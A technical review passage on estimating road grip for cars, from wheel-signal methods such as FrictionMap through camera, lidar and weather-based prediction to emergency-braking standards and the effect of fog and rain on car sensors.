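If the best evidence comes only occasionally, it may be better to analyse a whole drive's data afterwards. Ojala's *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) does this with a method called FrictionMap, which estimates μ at every point along a route the car has already driven. The method needs the car's basic dimensions and weights, and a rough idea of the slip at which its tyres reach their limit, but no model of the tyre's curve.

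The method first uses an extended Kalman filter to estimate 14 quantities, including the forces along and across the front and rear tyres, from satellite position and speed, accelerations, rate of turn, wheel speeds, engine torque and steering angle. To keep the model simple, it treats the left and right wheels of each axle as one. A smoother then works backwards through the recording and corrects each estimate using later data. This step cannot be used for estimates needed while driving, because the later data do not yet exist.

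Next, the method calculates the slip and discards nearly everything. If κ is the slip along the wheel's direction and α is the angle between where the wheel points and where it travels, it keeps only the moments when

√(κ² + tan²α) > 0.15

At this much slip, the tyre should be near its peak, so the force it transmits is about as much as the road can give. The method can then read off the grip as force over load:

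μ = √(F_x² + F_y²)/F_z

where F_x and F_y are the forces along and across the wheel, and F_z is the load. The load must include the weight that shifts forward under braking. In the car that Ojala simulated, each axle carries about 8,200 N at rest, and braking at 4 m/s² adds about 1,100 N to the front. If the front tyres then transmit 3,700 N, μ is 0.40. Ignoring the shift would give 0.45. The method divides the route into 20 m sections and keeps the five highest values of μ from each, because a sliding tyre also produces readings from either side of the peak.

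This leaves scattered points with gaps between them. A Gaussian process fills the gaps. It treats μ as an unknown, fairly smooth function of distance, and assumes that two places have more similar grip the closer together they are. In Ojala's version, the correlation between places a distance x apart is

(1 + √3x/ℓ)e^(−√3x/ℓ)

where ℓ is a length that the method fits to the data, anywhere between 10 and 500 m. If ℓ were 100 m, grip at points 20 m apart would have a correlation of 0.95, at 100 m apart 0.48, and at 300 m apart only 0.03. The process also gives a margin of uncertainty, which widens away from the measured points. Far from any of them, the estimate returns to the average of the points on the route. If a car crossed a patch of ice so gently that its tyres never slipped much, FrictionMap would give the ice roughly the average grip of the rest of the drive, with a wide margin.

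Ojala tested the method in a simulation, on a flat route with patches of different friction. The car accelerated, braked and steered hard, and Ojala added noise to its sensor readings. He ran joint and cascaded filters on the same data, each with two tyre models. He tried each combination with continuous updating and with an adaptive rule that ignores a tyre's readings when its slip is too small to distinguish from noise, making eight versions in all. The table gives the range over the two tyre models. The last column shows how often the true μ lay within one standard deviation of the estimate, which should happen about 68 percent of the time.

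| Method | Average error in μ | True value within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Joint filter | 0.26–0.28 | 29–38% |
| Cascaded filter | 0.29 | 8–9% |
| Joint filter, adaptive | 0.14 | 88–90% |
| Cascaded filter, adaptive | 0.10–0.11 | 89–90% |
| FrictionMap | 0.05 | 75% |

The continuously updating filters were badly wrong, and their stated error margins were far too narrow. An automated system relying on such a margin would not detect that its estimate had failed. The adaptive rule cut the error by about half or more and made the margins somewhat too wide, which is safer than too narrow. FrictionMap halved the error again. Its smoother's use of later data explains only part of this improvement, since the error rose only to 0.059 when Ojala removed the smoother.

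An average error of 0.05 in μ matters more on slippery roads. At 100 km/h, mistaking a μ of 0.35 for 0.40 means underestimating the braking distance by 14 m, while mistaking 0.10 for 0.15 means underestimating it by 131 m. The errors also varied along the route, because the estimate lagged where the surface changed and there were few points to fit.

The simulation also favoured all the methods. Ojala designed the route to push the tyres to their limit, and expects worse results in natural driving, where high slip is rare. The slip threshold of 0.15 is far above the few thousandths seen in normal driving, so a careful driver on a dry road might supply no usable points. The simulated road had no slopes or uneven surfaces, and the method has not yet been tested on data from a real car.

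### Recognising snow and ice while cruising

Machine learning offers a way to use the data from uneventful driving that FrictionMap discards. Its aim is more modest: to recognise the type of surface from faint patterns in the signals instead of calculating μ. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026), a study from the tyre maker Goodyear and the University of Illinois, describes an attempt to distinguish dry or damp roads from snow or ice while the car was cruising. The researchers collected about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow and ice, mostly on public roads, in an all-wheel-drive electric car with winter tyres. An optical sensor on the car identified the surface to provide the correct answers for training.

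They trained two models. The first combines many small decision trees and uses four quantities calculated from four seconds of driving, including the ratio between driven and non-driven wheel speeds and how quickly the slip varies. It works only when the car is going nearly straight at a nearly constant speed. The second is a neural network that uses two seconds of raw signals, including wheel speeds, wheel torques and accelerations, and it still works when the car turns or changes speed somewhat more.

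| | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dry or damp samples recognised | 98% | 99% |
| Share of snow or ice samples recognised | 92% | 89% |
| Share of snow or ice verdicts that were correct | 98% | 99% |

These results probably overstate how well the models perform. Each four-second sample starts a tenth of a second after the last, so neighbouring samples share almost 98 percent of their data. Hariharan and colleagues assigned samples to the training and test sets individually, so a test sample could have a near-copy in the training set. They acknowledge this problem. They also ran both models on separate drives, where the models usually recognised the surface, but they did not calculate error rates there.

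The last row of the table also depends on how common snow is. Judging by the figures, about half of the test samples came from snow or ice. If a driver spends 2 percent of the time on such roads, a model that wrongly reports snow in 2 percent of dry samples would be wrong in about half of its snow reports. Hariharan and colleagues reduce isolated errors by requiring 80 percent of 30 consecutive classifications to agree before the display changes. The expected delay is then about three seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 m.

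The neural network sometimes classified dry roads as snowy when the car accelerated or braked. It gave the most weight to the acceleration signals, which also pick up rough pavement and vibration from the car itself. The study covers one car on winter tyres, so it does not show whether the patterns would hold for other cars or summer tyres.

The study left out wet roads and slush, partly because tyres behave similarly on wet and dry roads at low slip, which also limits the slip-slope method. A warning of snow or ice would still be useful for automatic emergency braking, which commonly calculates when to brake as if the road were dry.

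### When the car starts to slide

Grip is much easier to estimate once the tyres pass their limit. Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, tested a simple method on a one-tenth-scale racing car. It compares the motion the controller commanded with the motion measured by a laser scanner and an accelerometer, and treats a large mismatch as sliding. The highest acceleration the car reached without sliding, divided by g, gives the friction coefficient, μ.

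On indoor tracks of tile, acrylic and cardboard, the method detected all 148 slides and raised two false alarms. Its detection times differed from video of the runs by 0.4 to 0.6 seconds on average. A full-size car at 100 km/h would travel 11 to 16 m in that time. The average error in μ was 0.04 on tile but 0.14 on acrylic, nearly as large as the real difference between the two surfaces (0.15). In a simulation of hard braking, Prokeš and colleagues' estimator settled on a new value only 0.06 seconds after a sudden drop in grip, because the tyres were already working near their peak.

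This is enough for a racing car that is always close to its limit. A car on a public road needs to know the grip before it brakes for a hazard, and until then it has usually been cruising. If it slides in a bend, the measurement comes too late to warn it about that bend, but can still help at the next one, or help cars behind if the first car can pass it on.

### Testing the grip on purpose

A car can estimate grip without waiting for a hard manoeuvre by driving the front wheels harder while braking the rear ones by the same amount, so that the tyres work hard but the speed stays the same. *Online and Offline Identification of Tyre Model Parameters* (Albinsson, 2018) shows that this is feasible and could supply an estimate whenever the driver or an on-board system requests one.

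The test requires considerable force. The car in Ojala's simulation has a load of about 8,200 N on each axle. To use 60 percent of the grip on a dry road, its front tyres must push with about 3,900 N while the rear tyres pull back just as hard. At 100 km/h, the motor would have to supply almost 110 kW for the test alone, and the rear brakes would turn that power into heat unless an electric motor recovered some of it. Albinsson and colleagues list stability, wear, energy consumption and comfort as the factors to keep within limits.

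Stability is the hardest of these on slippery roads, where the test would matter most. The engine in Albinsson and colleagues' earlier test car could raise the force by about 4,000 N per second, so a dry-road test would take about one second. On ice with μ = 0.1, the tyres would reach their limit after only 0.2 seconds. If the system did not stop in time, the front wheels would spin and the rear wheels would begin to lock, and sliding rear wheels can make the car turn around. If the force rises steadily, the system can stop the test at any point and still use the data collected up to then.

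Fichtinger and colleagues used a much gentler test. Their electric car had a motor on each axle and shifted a small part of the driving force back and forth between front and rear every eight seconds. All-wheel-drive cars particularly need such a test because they have no free-rolling wheels to compare with the driven ones. If the front and rear tyres use the same share of their grip, they slip equally, and comparing their speeds gives no information about grip.

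In the field tests, the extra force was about 500 N and used less than 0.05 of additional friction. The car accelerated repeatedly on a snow-covered frozen lake and on dry public roads nearby, and Fichtinger and colleagues joined the recordings to simulate changes of surface. Their estimator detected the changes quickly with the extra force and missed them without it. On a straight road, a skilled co-driver could hear cycles shorter than four seconds but noticed no difference in how the car behaved.

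Because the weaker test is gentle enough to be comfortable, it measures only changes in the slope. It can detect a change from asphalt to snow but may miss one from dry to wet asphalt, and it cannot supply the μ needed to calculate a stopping distance. The stronger test can measure μ, but only for the stretch of road under the wheels. If that stretch is icy, the car still has to stop on road that its tyres have not yet touched.

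## Predicting grip before the wheels reach it

Cause-based methods try to infer the grip of the road ahead from what covers it. A sensor identifies the covering, such as water, slush or ice, and software assigns it a value or range of μ.

### Recognising what covers the road

Snow is bright and rough, a wet road is dark and reflects lights, and a dry road is dull and even. Neural networks learn such differences from labelled photographs. *RoadFormer* (2025) describes RSCD, a collection of 370,000 such photographs in six friction classes: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. The images come from only about 240 km of road, an average of one every 65 cm, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

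An ordinary camera has trouble telling black ice from a film of water because both are dark and shiny. Near-infrared light can separate them because water and ice absorb its wavelengths differently. Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data*, describe a commercial road sensor that shines lasers of three wavelengths at the road and measures how much light returns. It then estimates the thickness of any water, ice or snow, and from that the grip, 40 times a second. But it measures only a small spot near the car, and Maanpää and colleagues assume that its grip readings are accurate to within 0.1 at best.

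Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, reaches much further. It also records reflectance, the strength of the returning light. The lidar on Maanpää and colleagues' research car works at 903 nanometres, where water and ice also absorb light differently. But with a single wavelength, a change in the asphalt may look like a change in what covers it.

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, which can differ between snow and cleared road. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Tracking the Invisible*, combined a thermal camera with an ordinary one to find wheel tracks, where tyres usually grip better, on snow-covered roads. To label the training images, they used the car's recorded satellite positions to mark where its wheels went next. The method shows a car where to drive but does not estimate μ.

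### Learning from the road the car then drove over

A network that predicts grip needs correct grip values to learn from, and these are hard to collect for the road ahead. Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, labelled each image with one reading from a sensor aimed at the road below the bumper. They acknowledge that this treats the whole visible road as equally slippery, even when it has bare wheel tracks between ridges of snow.

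Maanpää and colleagues trained a neural network to predict grip from camera pictures of the road ahead. They drove 1,538 km in Finland over 37 hours, by day and night, on dry, wet, slushy and snowy roads. After the camera took a picture, the car drove over some of the road shown in it, and a three-wavelength sensor measured the grip there. The researchers used the car's recorded path to match each measurement to its spot in the picture. From these measurements, the network learned to predict grip across the whole picture.

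The test locations were at least 55 m from the training locations, and the network was also tested on three separate drives. The table gives the typical error in μ (the root mean square error). Its last row shows how much the measured grip varied, which is roughly the error from always guessing the average grip of that set.

| Input | Test locations | Snowfall, dark | Snowy, daylight | Wet and slushy |
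|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| Lidar reflectance | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.094 |
| Camera, lidar and thermal cameras | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.099 |
| Variation in measured grip | 0.201 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.159 |

Lidar alone did as well as the camera at the test locations and slightly better on the separate drives. Errors were larger on those drives, and on the dark one the camera did no better than always predicting that drive's average grip. The network predicted that the road was slippery in general, but hardly distinguished which parts were worse. In one scene, it also failed to predict the low grip of an area under deep water.

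The reference grip values were themselves estimates from an optical sensor, not measurements from a braking tyre, and they covered only the first 50 m of road ahead of the camera. On snow with μ = 0.35, a car can stop within 50 m from 51 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, or from 61 km/h with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. A faster car needs grip estimates for road more than 50 m ahead.

Grip is harder to predict farther ahead because a camera views the road there at a shallower angle. For a camera 1.4 m above the ground, a one-metre length of road spans about 0.8 degrees vertically at 10 m but only 0.03 degrees at 50 m, so the camera captures about 25 times less vertical detail at the greater distance.

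### Dusk, night and unfamiliar places

A network may also fail when the light differs from that in its training images. Shigesawa, Yagi and colleagues tested this around Sapporo, Japan, in *Winter Road Surface Condition Recognition in Snowy Regions Based on Image-to-Image Translation* (2025). They used images from a camera in a car and six classes of road surface: dry, semi-wet, wet, slush, ice and snow. Random guessing would score about 17 percent. A network trained on daytime images classified 80 percent of daytime images correctly, but only 42 percent at night. One trained on images from after 4 p.m. scored 78 percent at night and 32 percent by day.

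A car could switch between the two networks at a fixed time, but dusk is neither full daylight nor full darkness. Shigesawa and colleagues instead used another network to redraw each picture as it might look in standard daylight and in standard darkness. They then combined the results of four classifiers, two working on the original picture and two on the redrawn ones. The method scored 82 percent by day, 80 percent at night and 78 percent at dusk.

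By day the method recognised ice, the class that matters most, better than any other surface, but it did worse on ice at night and at dusk. Its F-score for ice, which combines the share of ice it found with the share of its ice verdicts that were correct, was 0.89 by day, 0.71 at night and 0.67 at dusk, when the test included only 50 images of ice. Redrawing also introduced errors, and in one case it gave a wet road a white texture, which the method classified as snow. The test images came from the same winter and area as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in other cities.

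Sutter, Sulia and colleagues (2025), in *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning*, tested how well a neural network classifies road conditions in unfamiliar places. They labelled 21,653 images from 45 of New York State's roadside traffic cameras as severe snow, snow, wet, dry or poor visibility, with a small separate set for blocked cameras. The network classified 81 percent of images correctly when the same cameras supplied images for both training and checking, and 69 percent when the images came from cameras not used in training.

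Adding a weather forecast recovered most of the lost accuracy. The forecast gave temperature, humidity, wind, cloud, rain or melted snow, and new snow depth for points 3 km apart. On the final test, which used unfamiliar cameras, it raised accuracy from 68 to 80 percent, and averaging several models brought this to 81.5 percent. The share of dry roads that the system recognised rose from 66 to 90 percent. Part of this gain may come from how the pictures were labelled, because the people who labelled unclear ones also consulted weather-station data.

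About 95 percent of the remaining errors were between neighbouring classes, such as snow and wet. That is close enough for a highway agency deciding where to send ploughs, but grip can differ twofold between neighbouring classes. The system also has no class for ice, so it would classify black ice as something else, probably wet or dry road.

Sutter and colleagues trained a second network to recognise blocked cameras, a simple form of degradation detection. It detected 88 percent of blocked views and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of clear ones, but the training and test data together included only 164 blocked images.

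### Why surfaces that look alike differ in grip

Correctly classifying the road surface still leaves much of the uncertainty about grip. Maanpää and colleagues' sensor gave grip readings of about 0.82 for dry road and 0.35 for snow. Wet roads were usually below 0.8, and the lowest readings, about 0.1, came from ice and very deep water. Wetness is easier to see in a picture than water depth.

Grip also varies between types of ice. *Theoretical Study on Recognition of Icy Road Surface Condition by Low-THz Frequencies* (2021) cites a friction coefficient of about 0.3 for a tyre on slightly rough ice at −10 °C. Wet ice near its melting point gives about 0.1. From 60 km/h, the braking distance is 47 m on the rough ice and 142 m on the wet ice, yet the two may look the same to a camera. Measuring the road's temperature as well would help to distinguish them. Grip also depends on the car's tyres,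 which cannot be assessed by looking at the road.

*Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the Finnish recordings to measure how much these differences matter. In one of its methods, a network classifies each part of the image as dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy, and the method then looks up how grip was distributed on that surface in the training data. The method's typical error on the test set was 0.088, and replacing the network's classes with the road sensor's only reduced it to 0.087. On the snowy daylight drive, the sensor's classes increased the error from 0.12 to 0.18, probably because the snow there had more grip than the snow in the training data, and the network gave less extreme estimates when it was unsure of the class.

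### Predicting a range

A single predicted value of μ can be badly wrong, so a system can predict an interval instead. A 90 percent prediction interval should contain the true value 90 percent of the time, with 5 percent of cases above it and 5 percent below. The lower limit matters most for safety, because a car that plans for that much grip should have at least that much 95 percent of the time.

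The method based on surface types produces such a range by combining its classes. If P(c) is the probability that the surface belongs to class c, and q_c(g) is how often that class has grip g, the combined distribution is

p(g) = Σ P(c) q_c(g)

with the sum taken over all the classes. Suppose that grip is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 on wet roads, and between 0.1 and 0.3 on ice. If the network gives a 90 percent probability to wet and 10 percent to ice, the average is 0.65 but the lower limit is 0.20. With 50 m of sight distance, the highest safe speed is 63 km/h for the average and 41 km/h for the lower limit.

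If the probability of ice drops to 4 percent, the lower limit rises to 0.60 and the safe speed to 61 km/h. A small change in the network's output can change the safe speed by 20 km/h, so the network has to get the probabilities right as well as the classes.

Maanpää and colleagues compared this method with four others that predict grip directly. The table shows how often the measured grip was above the lower limit. The target is 95 percent of the time.

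| How the method sets the lower limit | Test locations | Snowfall, dark | Snowy, daylight | Wet and slushy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 89.9% | 82.2% | 91.6% | 75.4% |
| Ten runs of one network with random parts switched off | 89.5% | 80.1% | 86.6% | 67.5% |
| Network predicts an average and a spread | 96.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Network predicts the limits themselves | 93.4% | 84.8% | 93.6% | 72.4% |
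| Surface types | 97.3% | 88.8% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

Predicting the limits directly gave the most accurate intervals at the test locations. But on the wet and slushy drive, more than a quarter of the measurements fell below the predicted lower limit, when only a twentieth should have. Nothing in that network's output showed that its limits had become unreliable. The surface-type method remained the most reliable, but its 90 percent intervals were about three times as wide, averaging 0.20. It sometimes set a very low limit on clearly good road, which would make a car relying on it slow down unnecessarily.

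At 90 km/h, a car reaches road 50 m ahead in two seconds, and its wheel signals can then confirm or contradict the camera's prediction. Hariharan and colleagues recommend running several independent methods, based on images, weather data and wheel signals, and treating their agreement as a measure of confidence.

The camera also helps the wheel-based methods, which provide little information while a car cruises. The review *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles* describes tests on an electric car in which a camera's output guided a wheel-based estimator. The combination settled on a value in about 0.5 seconds, while the wheel-based estimator alone did not settle for a long time.

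### Warnings from other cars and from the roadside

Some ice is too far away for any sensor on the car to detect, or is hidden round a bend. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and must slow to 45 km/h before it reaches an icy stretch, because that is the highest safe speed on the slipperiest ice with 100 m of sight distance. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it has to start 154 m before the ice.

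A car that has already crossed an icy stretch could warn others. It can generate a report when its anti-lock brakes or stability control intervene, or when force and slip show that the tyres have reached their limit. The car sends the report, with its position, direction and the time, by radio to cars nearby or over the mobile network to a server that alerts cars approaching the spot. Ojala proposes FrictionMap as a source for a shared database of this kind, which would let cars plan for slippery stretches. A server can filter out false reports by waiting for matching reports from several cars, but this delays real warnings.

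Reports can go out of date within minutes. Sutter and colleagues show two pictures from a camera in Buffalo, taken five minutes apart, between which snow builds up on the road. A car at 80 km/h travels almost 7 km in that time. *WTConv–TimesNet for Road Icing State Classification with IWOA-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that a road can pass abruptly from one stage of icing to the next, and that conventional methods often misjudge the stage in fast-changing weather. Salt or sunshine can also clear the ice while the warning is still active, and drivers who keep getting warnings about bare road will learn to ignore them.

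The number of cars needed follows from how long a report stays valid. If cars send q usable reports an hour from a given spot, at random times, the chance that the latest is no older than T hours is

1 − e^(−qT)

Suppose one car in ten can send reports, and one in ten of those brakes or slides hard enough at the spot to measure its grip. A motorway with 2,000 cars an hour then produces 20 reports an hour, and the chance of having one from the last five minutes is 81 percent. A 95 percent chance would take 36 reports an hour. A country road with 60 cars an hour produces 0.6 reports an hour, and the chance is only 5 percent. Coverage is worst on quiet roads, which may also be the last to get salt. A road without reports may be safe or only empty, so a car cannot treat the lack of reports as evidence of good grip, and the first driver to reach new ice never gets a warning from another car.

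Roadside cameras and forecasts do not depend on traffic. New York has about 2,400 cameras, and Sutter and colleagues' system could update the road condition at each one every five minutes. The system also uses a statewide forecast, from which the team took values predicted two hours ahead. But a camera shows only its own stretch of road, and a forecast for points 3 km apart cannot identify a shaded bend or a bridge that freezes first.

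### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking shows why knowing the grip in advance would be useful. The system compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. Hariharan and colleagues explain that present systems assume dry-road friction to avoid false alarms.

At 60 km/h on a dry road with μ = 0.8, a car needs 17.7 m to stop. Suppose the system waits until the last moment and brakes 17.7 m before a stationary car. If the real friction coefficient is μ and the system assumed μ₀, the car hits the obstacle at

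v√(1 − μ/μ₀)

where v is the speed at which it began to brake. With μ = 0.3, it hits at 47 km/h.

| Real μ | Braking distance from 60 km/h | Latest start of braking, in seconds before impact | Impact speed if braking starts at 17.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 m | 1.1 | 0 km/h |
| 0.4 | 35 m | 2.1 | 42 km/h |
| 0.3 | 47 m | 2.8 | 47 km/h |
| 0.2 | 71 m | 4.2 | 52 km/h |
| 0.1 | 142 m | 8.5 | 56 km/h |

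The third column explains the dry-road assumption. A driver who has not reacted by about one second before impact probably will not. Four or eight seconds before, the driver may be about to brake or change lanes, or the car ahead may move off. A system that always allowed for ice would brake hard needlessly many times a day and could cause rear-end collisions.

Even a rough estimate of grip would help. Suppose the real μ is 0.3 and the system estimates 0.4, an error about as large as Maanpää and colleagues found on unfamiliar drives. Braking would start 35 m before the obstacle, and the impact speed would fall from 47 to 30 km/h. If the system estimated 0.2, it would start braking 24 m too early. The car would stop safely, but the driver might see the braking as a false alarm. A maker could reduce this risk by warning the driver early when grip is uncertain and delaying the hard braking.

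The American motoring organisation AAA has tested these systems in simulated rain. Its *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) covers four 2020-model cars but gives emergency-braking results for only three, because the fourth did not use its camera for braking. Each of the three approached a stationary dummy car with its wipers running while a nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute onto the windscreen. The cars hit the dummy in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33 percent at 35 mph (56 km/h), but these figures are rough because there were at most twelve runs at each speed. Dirtying the windscreen with insects and soil led to no collisions.

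The asphalt stayed dry in these tests and no water reached the radar, so the collisions came from the camera's poorer view. A wet road would have added to the danger by reducing grip. By the formula above, a system that assumed μ = 0.8 and braked at the last moment from 56 km/h on a road with μ = 0.4 would hit the obstacle at 40 km/h, even with a perfect view. Newer cars may do better, as AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that 2024 models were nearly twice as likely as 2017–2018 models to avoid a collision at speeds up to 35 mph.

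US law will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car must avoid a stationary vehicle from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver. The test takes place on dry, uniform pavement with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02, at temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, with clean sensors and no rain, snow or fog.

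That surface is near the top of the range of 0.66 to 1.05 that Müller and Müller measured on dry asphalt in Berlin. A car that only just passed the test at 80 km/h would start braking about 25 m before the obstacle. If it braked from the same point on an ordinary dry road with μ = 0.8, it would hit the obstacle at 37 km/h, and on a wet road with μ = 0.4 it would hit it at 62 km/h. Makers can add a margin by having the car brake earlier, but the standard also tests for false alarms by requiring that the car not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks.

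The system must also continuously detect faults, including sensors blocked by dirt or other material, and show the driver a warning light. The standard does not require it to detect a slippery road.

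## Measuring fog from a moving car: Waymo's weather sensing in San Francisco

A cruising car gathers little information about grip, but its cameras and lasers collect signals all the time, and fog weakens them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used this effect to make its cars work as weather stations. In 2022 it described how they had mapped the fog in San Francisco.

### How fog hides an object

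Fog removes some of the light coming from an object and adds light of its own. Suppose the object has brightness L₀ up close and stands against a horizon of brightness L_h. At distance x, a fraction e^(−βx) of the object's light arrives, where β measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens a beam. Droplets along the way also scatter daylight towards the observer. The object's apparent brightness is

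L = L₀e^(−βx) + L_h(1 − e^(−βx))

Contrast is the difference between L and L_h, divided by L_h. If C₀ is the contrast in clear air, the contrast at distance x is

C = C₀e^(−βx)

This is Koschmieder's law, which dates from 1924. A black object starts with a contrast of 100 percent and disappears when the contrast falls to the smallest value the eye can detect. With a threshold of 5 percent, the visibility V is

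V = ln(20)/β ≈ 3/β

Koschmieder's threshold of 2 percent gives a visibility of about 3.9/β, while a threshold of 5 percent gives about 3/β. Fog with β = 0.03 per metre therefore has a visibility of 130 m by the first convention and 100 m by the second. *Measurement of Visibility*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), lists proposed thresholds from 0.77 to 20 percent and adopts 5 percent. The matching definition for instruments is the distance over which a beam of light loses 95 percent of its strength. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, most weather stations now have sensors that measure this distance.

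The law applies to dark objects seen by day, and lamps at night are visible from further away. By the WMO guide's formula, an eye that can detect a millionth of a lux would see a 10-candela lamp from about 190 m in fog with 100 m visibility. A driver may therefore see the tail lights ahead long before an unlit obstacle.

### Estimating the fog's density from a car

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the fog reduces the echo to e^(−2βx) of its clear-air strength. With 100 m visibility, an echo from 100 m away falls to e^(−6), or about 0.25 percent. The table compares this loss with the loss of contrast for an object 50 m away. The three densest fogs come from *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes.

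| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Lidar echo left from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 0.006 | 74% | 55% |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% |

A car can run this calculation backwards. If the echo from a wall 50 m away has dropped to 5 percent of its known clear-air strength, β is ln(20)/(2 × 50), or 0.03. But fog also wets the wall, and *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (Li, Duthon and colleagues, 2020) points out that a film of water makes a surface reflect less. If the water halved the wall's reflection, the car would calculate a visibility of 81 m instead of 100 m. In thin fog, the same mistake would turn a visibility of 1,000 m into 300 m.

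The droplets also return echoes, and how quickly these fade with distance gives β without a known target. ISO's *Air quality*, a standard for weather lidars, limits this kind of measurement to visibilities between 30 m and 2,000 m. Car lidars can at least recognise the type of weather. *LiDAR-Based Snowfall Level Classification for Safe Autonomous Driving* describes how Rivero, a researcher, pointed a car lidar at a patch of asphalt for nine months and learned to use its readings to tell clear, foggy, rainy and snowy conditions apart.

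Cameras can measure β if they view the same object from several known distances. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with a pair of cameras on a moving car. The software tracks fixed points in the scene and calculates the distance to each as the car approaches. Suppose a dark post is 33 brightness units darker than the horizon at 50 m, and 60 units darker at 30 m. Then β is ln(60/33)/20, or 0.03, and the visibility is 100 m.

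This calculation is sensitive to the horizon's brightness. If the software sets it 10 units too high, the differences become 43 and 70, and the calculated visibility becomes 123 m. Earlier methods estimated the horizon's brightness first, so any error carried over into β. Ding and colleagues fit β, the horizon's brightness and the true brightness of every point together, and assume that the fog is uniform only within the area around the car. Their method gave the most accurate results in simulated fog, but they judged its performance in real fog only qualitatively. It works by day and does not apply to rain or snow, which vary too much over short distances and times.

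An older method needs only one image. It uses the known distance to the road surface at each row of the image, but it requires a flat, uniform road and a view of the sky.

### Cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

The table gives the main effects of weather and light on each sensor. Radar, which times the echoes of radio waves, is the least affected in most of these conditions.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
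|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Weak echoes, and false ones from droplets | Droplets in the air have almost no effect |
| Heavy rain | Poor contrast, drops on the window | Weaker echoes | Weaker echoes at long range |
| Spray | Hidden vehicles, dirty window | False echoes from the spray | Small effect |
| Snow | Poor contrast, covered window | Flakes block and reflect the beams | Small effect unless snow covers the sensor |
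| Low sun | Glare | Some interference when the sun is near the target | No effect |

Fog disturbs lidar more than radar because lidar uses shorter wavelengths. Panwar and colleagues explain that the waves of a 77 GHz car radar are about 4 mm long, and fog droplets, at 0.001 to 0.04 mm, are too small to disturb them much. Lidar wavelengths are close to the size of the droplets, so the droplets scatter lidar light strongly. If the echo from the droplets is stronger than the echo from an object behind them, the lidar records a false point in front of the object.

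Li and colleagues measured how fog affects lidar in a 30 m fog chamber in France. They filled it with fog until visibility was about 10 m, let the fog clear, and noted when a lidar first gave the correct distance to each target. In clear air, this lidar could detect a target that reflects 80 percent of the light from 200 m away. The table shows the visibility the lidar needed, estimated with a model they fitted to the measurements.

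| Distance to target | Target that reflects about 1% of the light | Highly reflective traffic sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 10 m |
| 15 m | 99 m | 11 m |
| 20 m | 103 m | 12 m |
| 25 m | 135 m | 14 m |

The test car's tyres and windows reflected about 1 percent of the light. The lidar's range for such dark surfaces was less than a fifth of the visibility distance, but it could detect the sign from beyond the visibility distance. The figures for dark targets are rough, with average errors of about 22 m at the longer distances, and newer lidars may do better.

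Other figures for lidar are harder to interpret. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites a finding that lidar returned no points beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m. It also cites a 25 percent loss of range in fog, but *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* notes that the researchers who measured this loss had no accurate record of the fog's density. The review says controlled experiments found a 30 percent loss of range in rain of 45 mm an hour, but *Empirical Analysis* says this figure came from a simulation.

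Test facilities can also mislead by making less rain than they advertise. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that at one outdoor site in Europe, a nominal rate of 50 mm an hour was about 31 mm.

Natural weather avoids that problem, though it takes years to collect. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, report on a site at Cardington in England, where Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office left sensors running from January 2022 to March 2024. The sensors pointed at fixed targets up to 250 m away, and weather instruments stood at several places on the site. Smith and colleagues analysed a few days in detail:

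- In rain of more than 100 mm an hour, with some hail, the radar echo from a target at 175 m fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength, and the target almost vanished. On average that day, each extra 10 mm an hour removed about 30 percent of the remaining echo.
- In fog, the strength of the lidar echo rose with visibility up to about 750 m and then levelled off.
- In heavy rain, the camera's sharpness rose with visibility up to about 1,000 m. During lighter rain later that day, of less than 7 mm an hour, drops on the camera's window sometimes blurred the picture more than the earlier downpour had.

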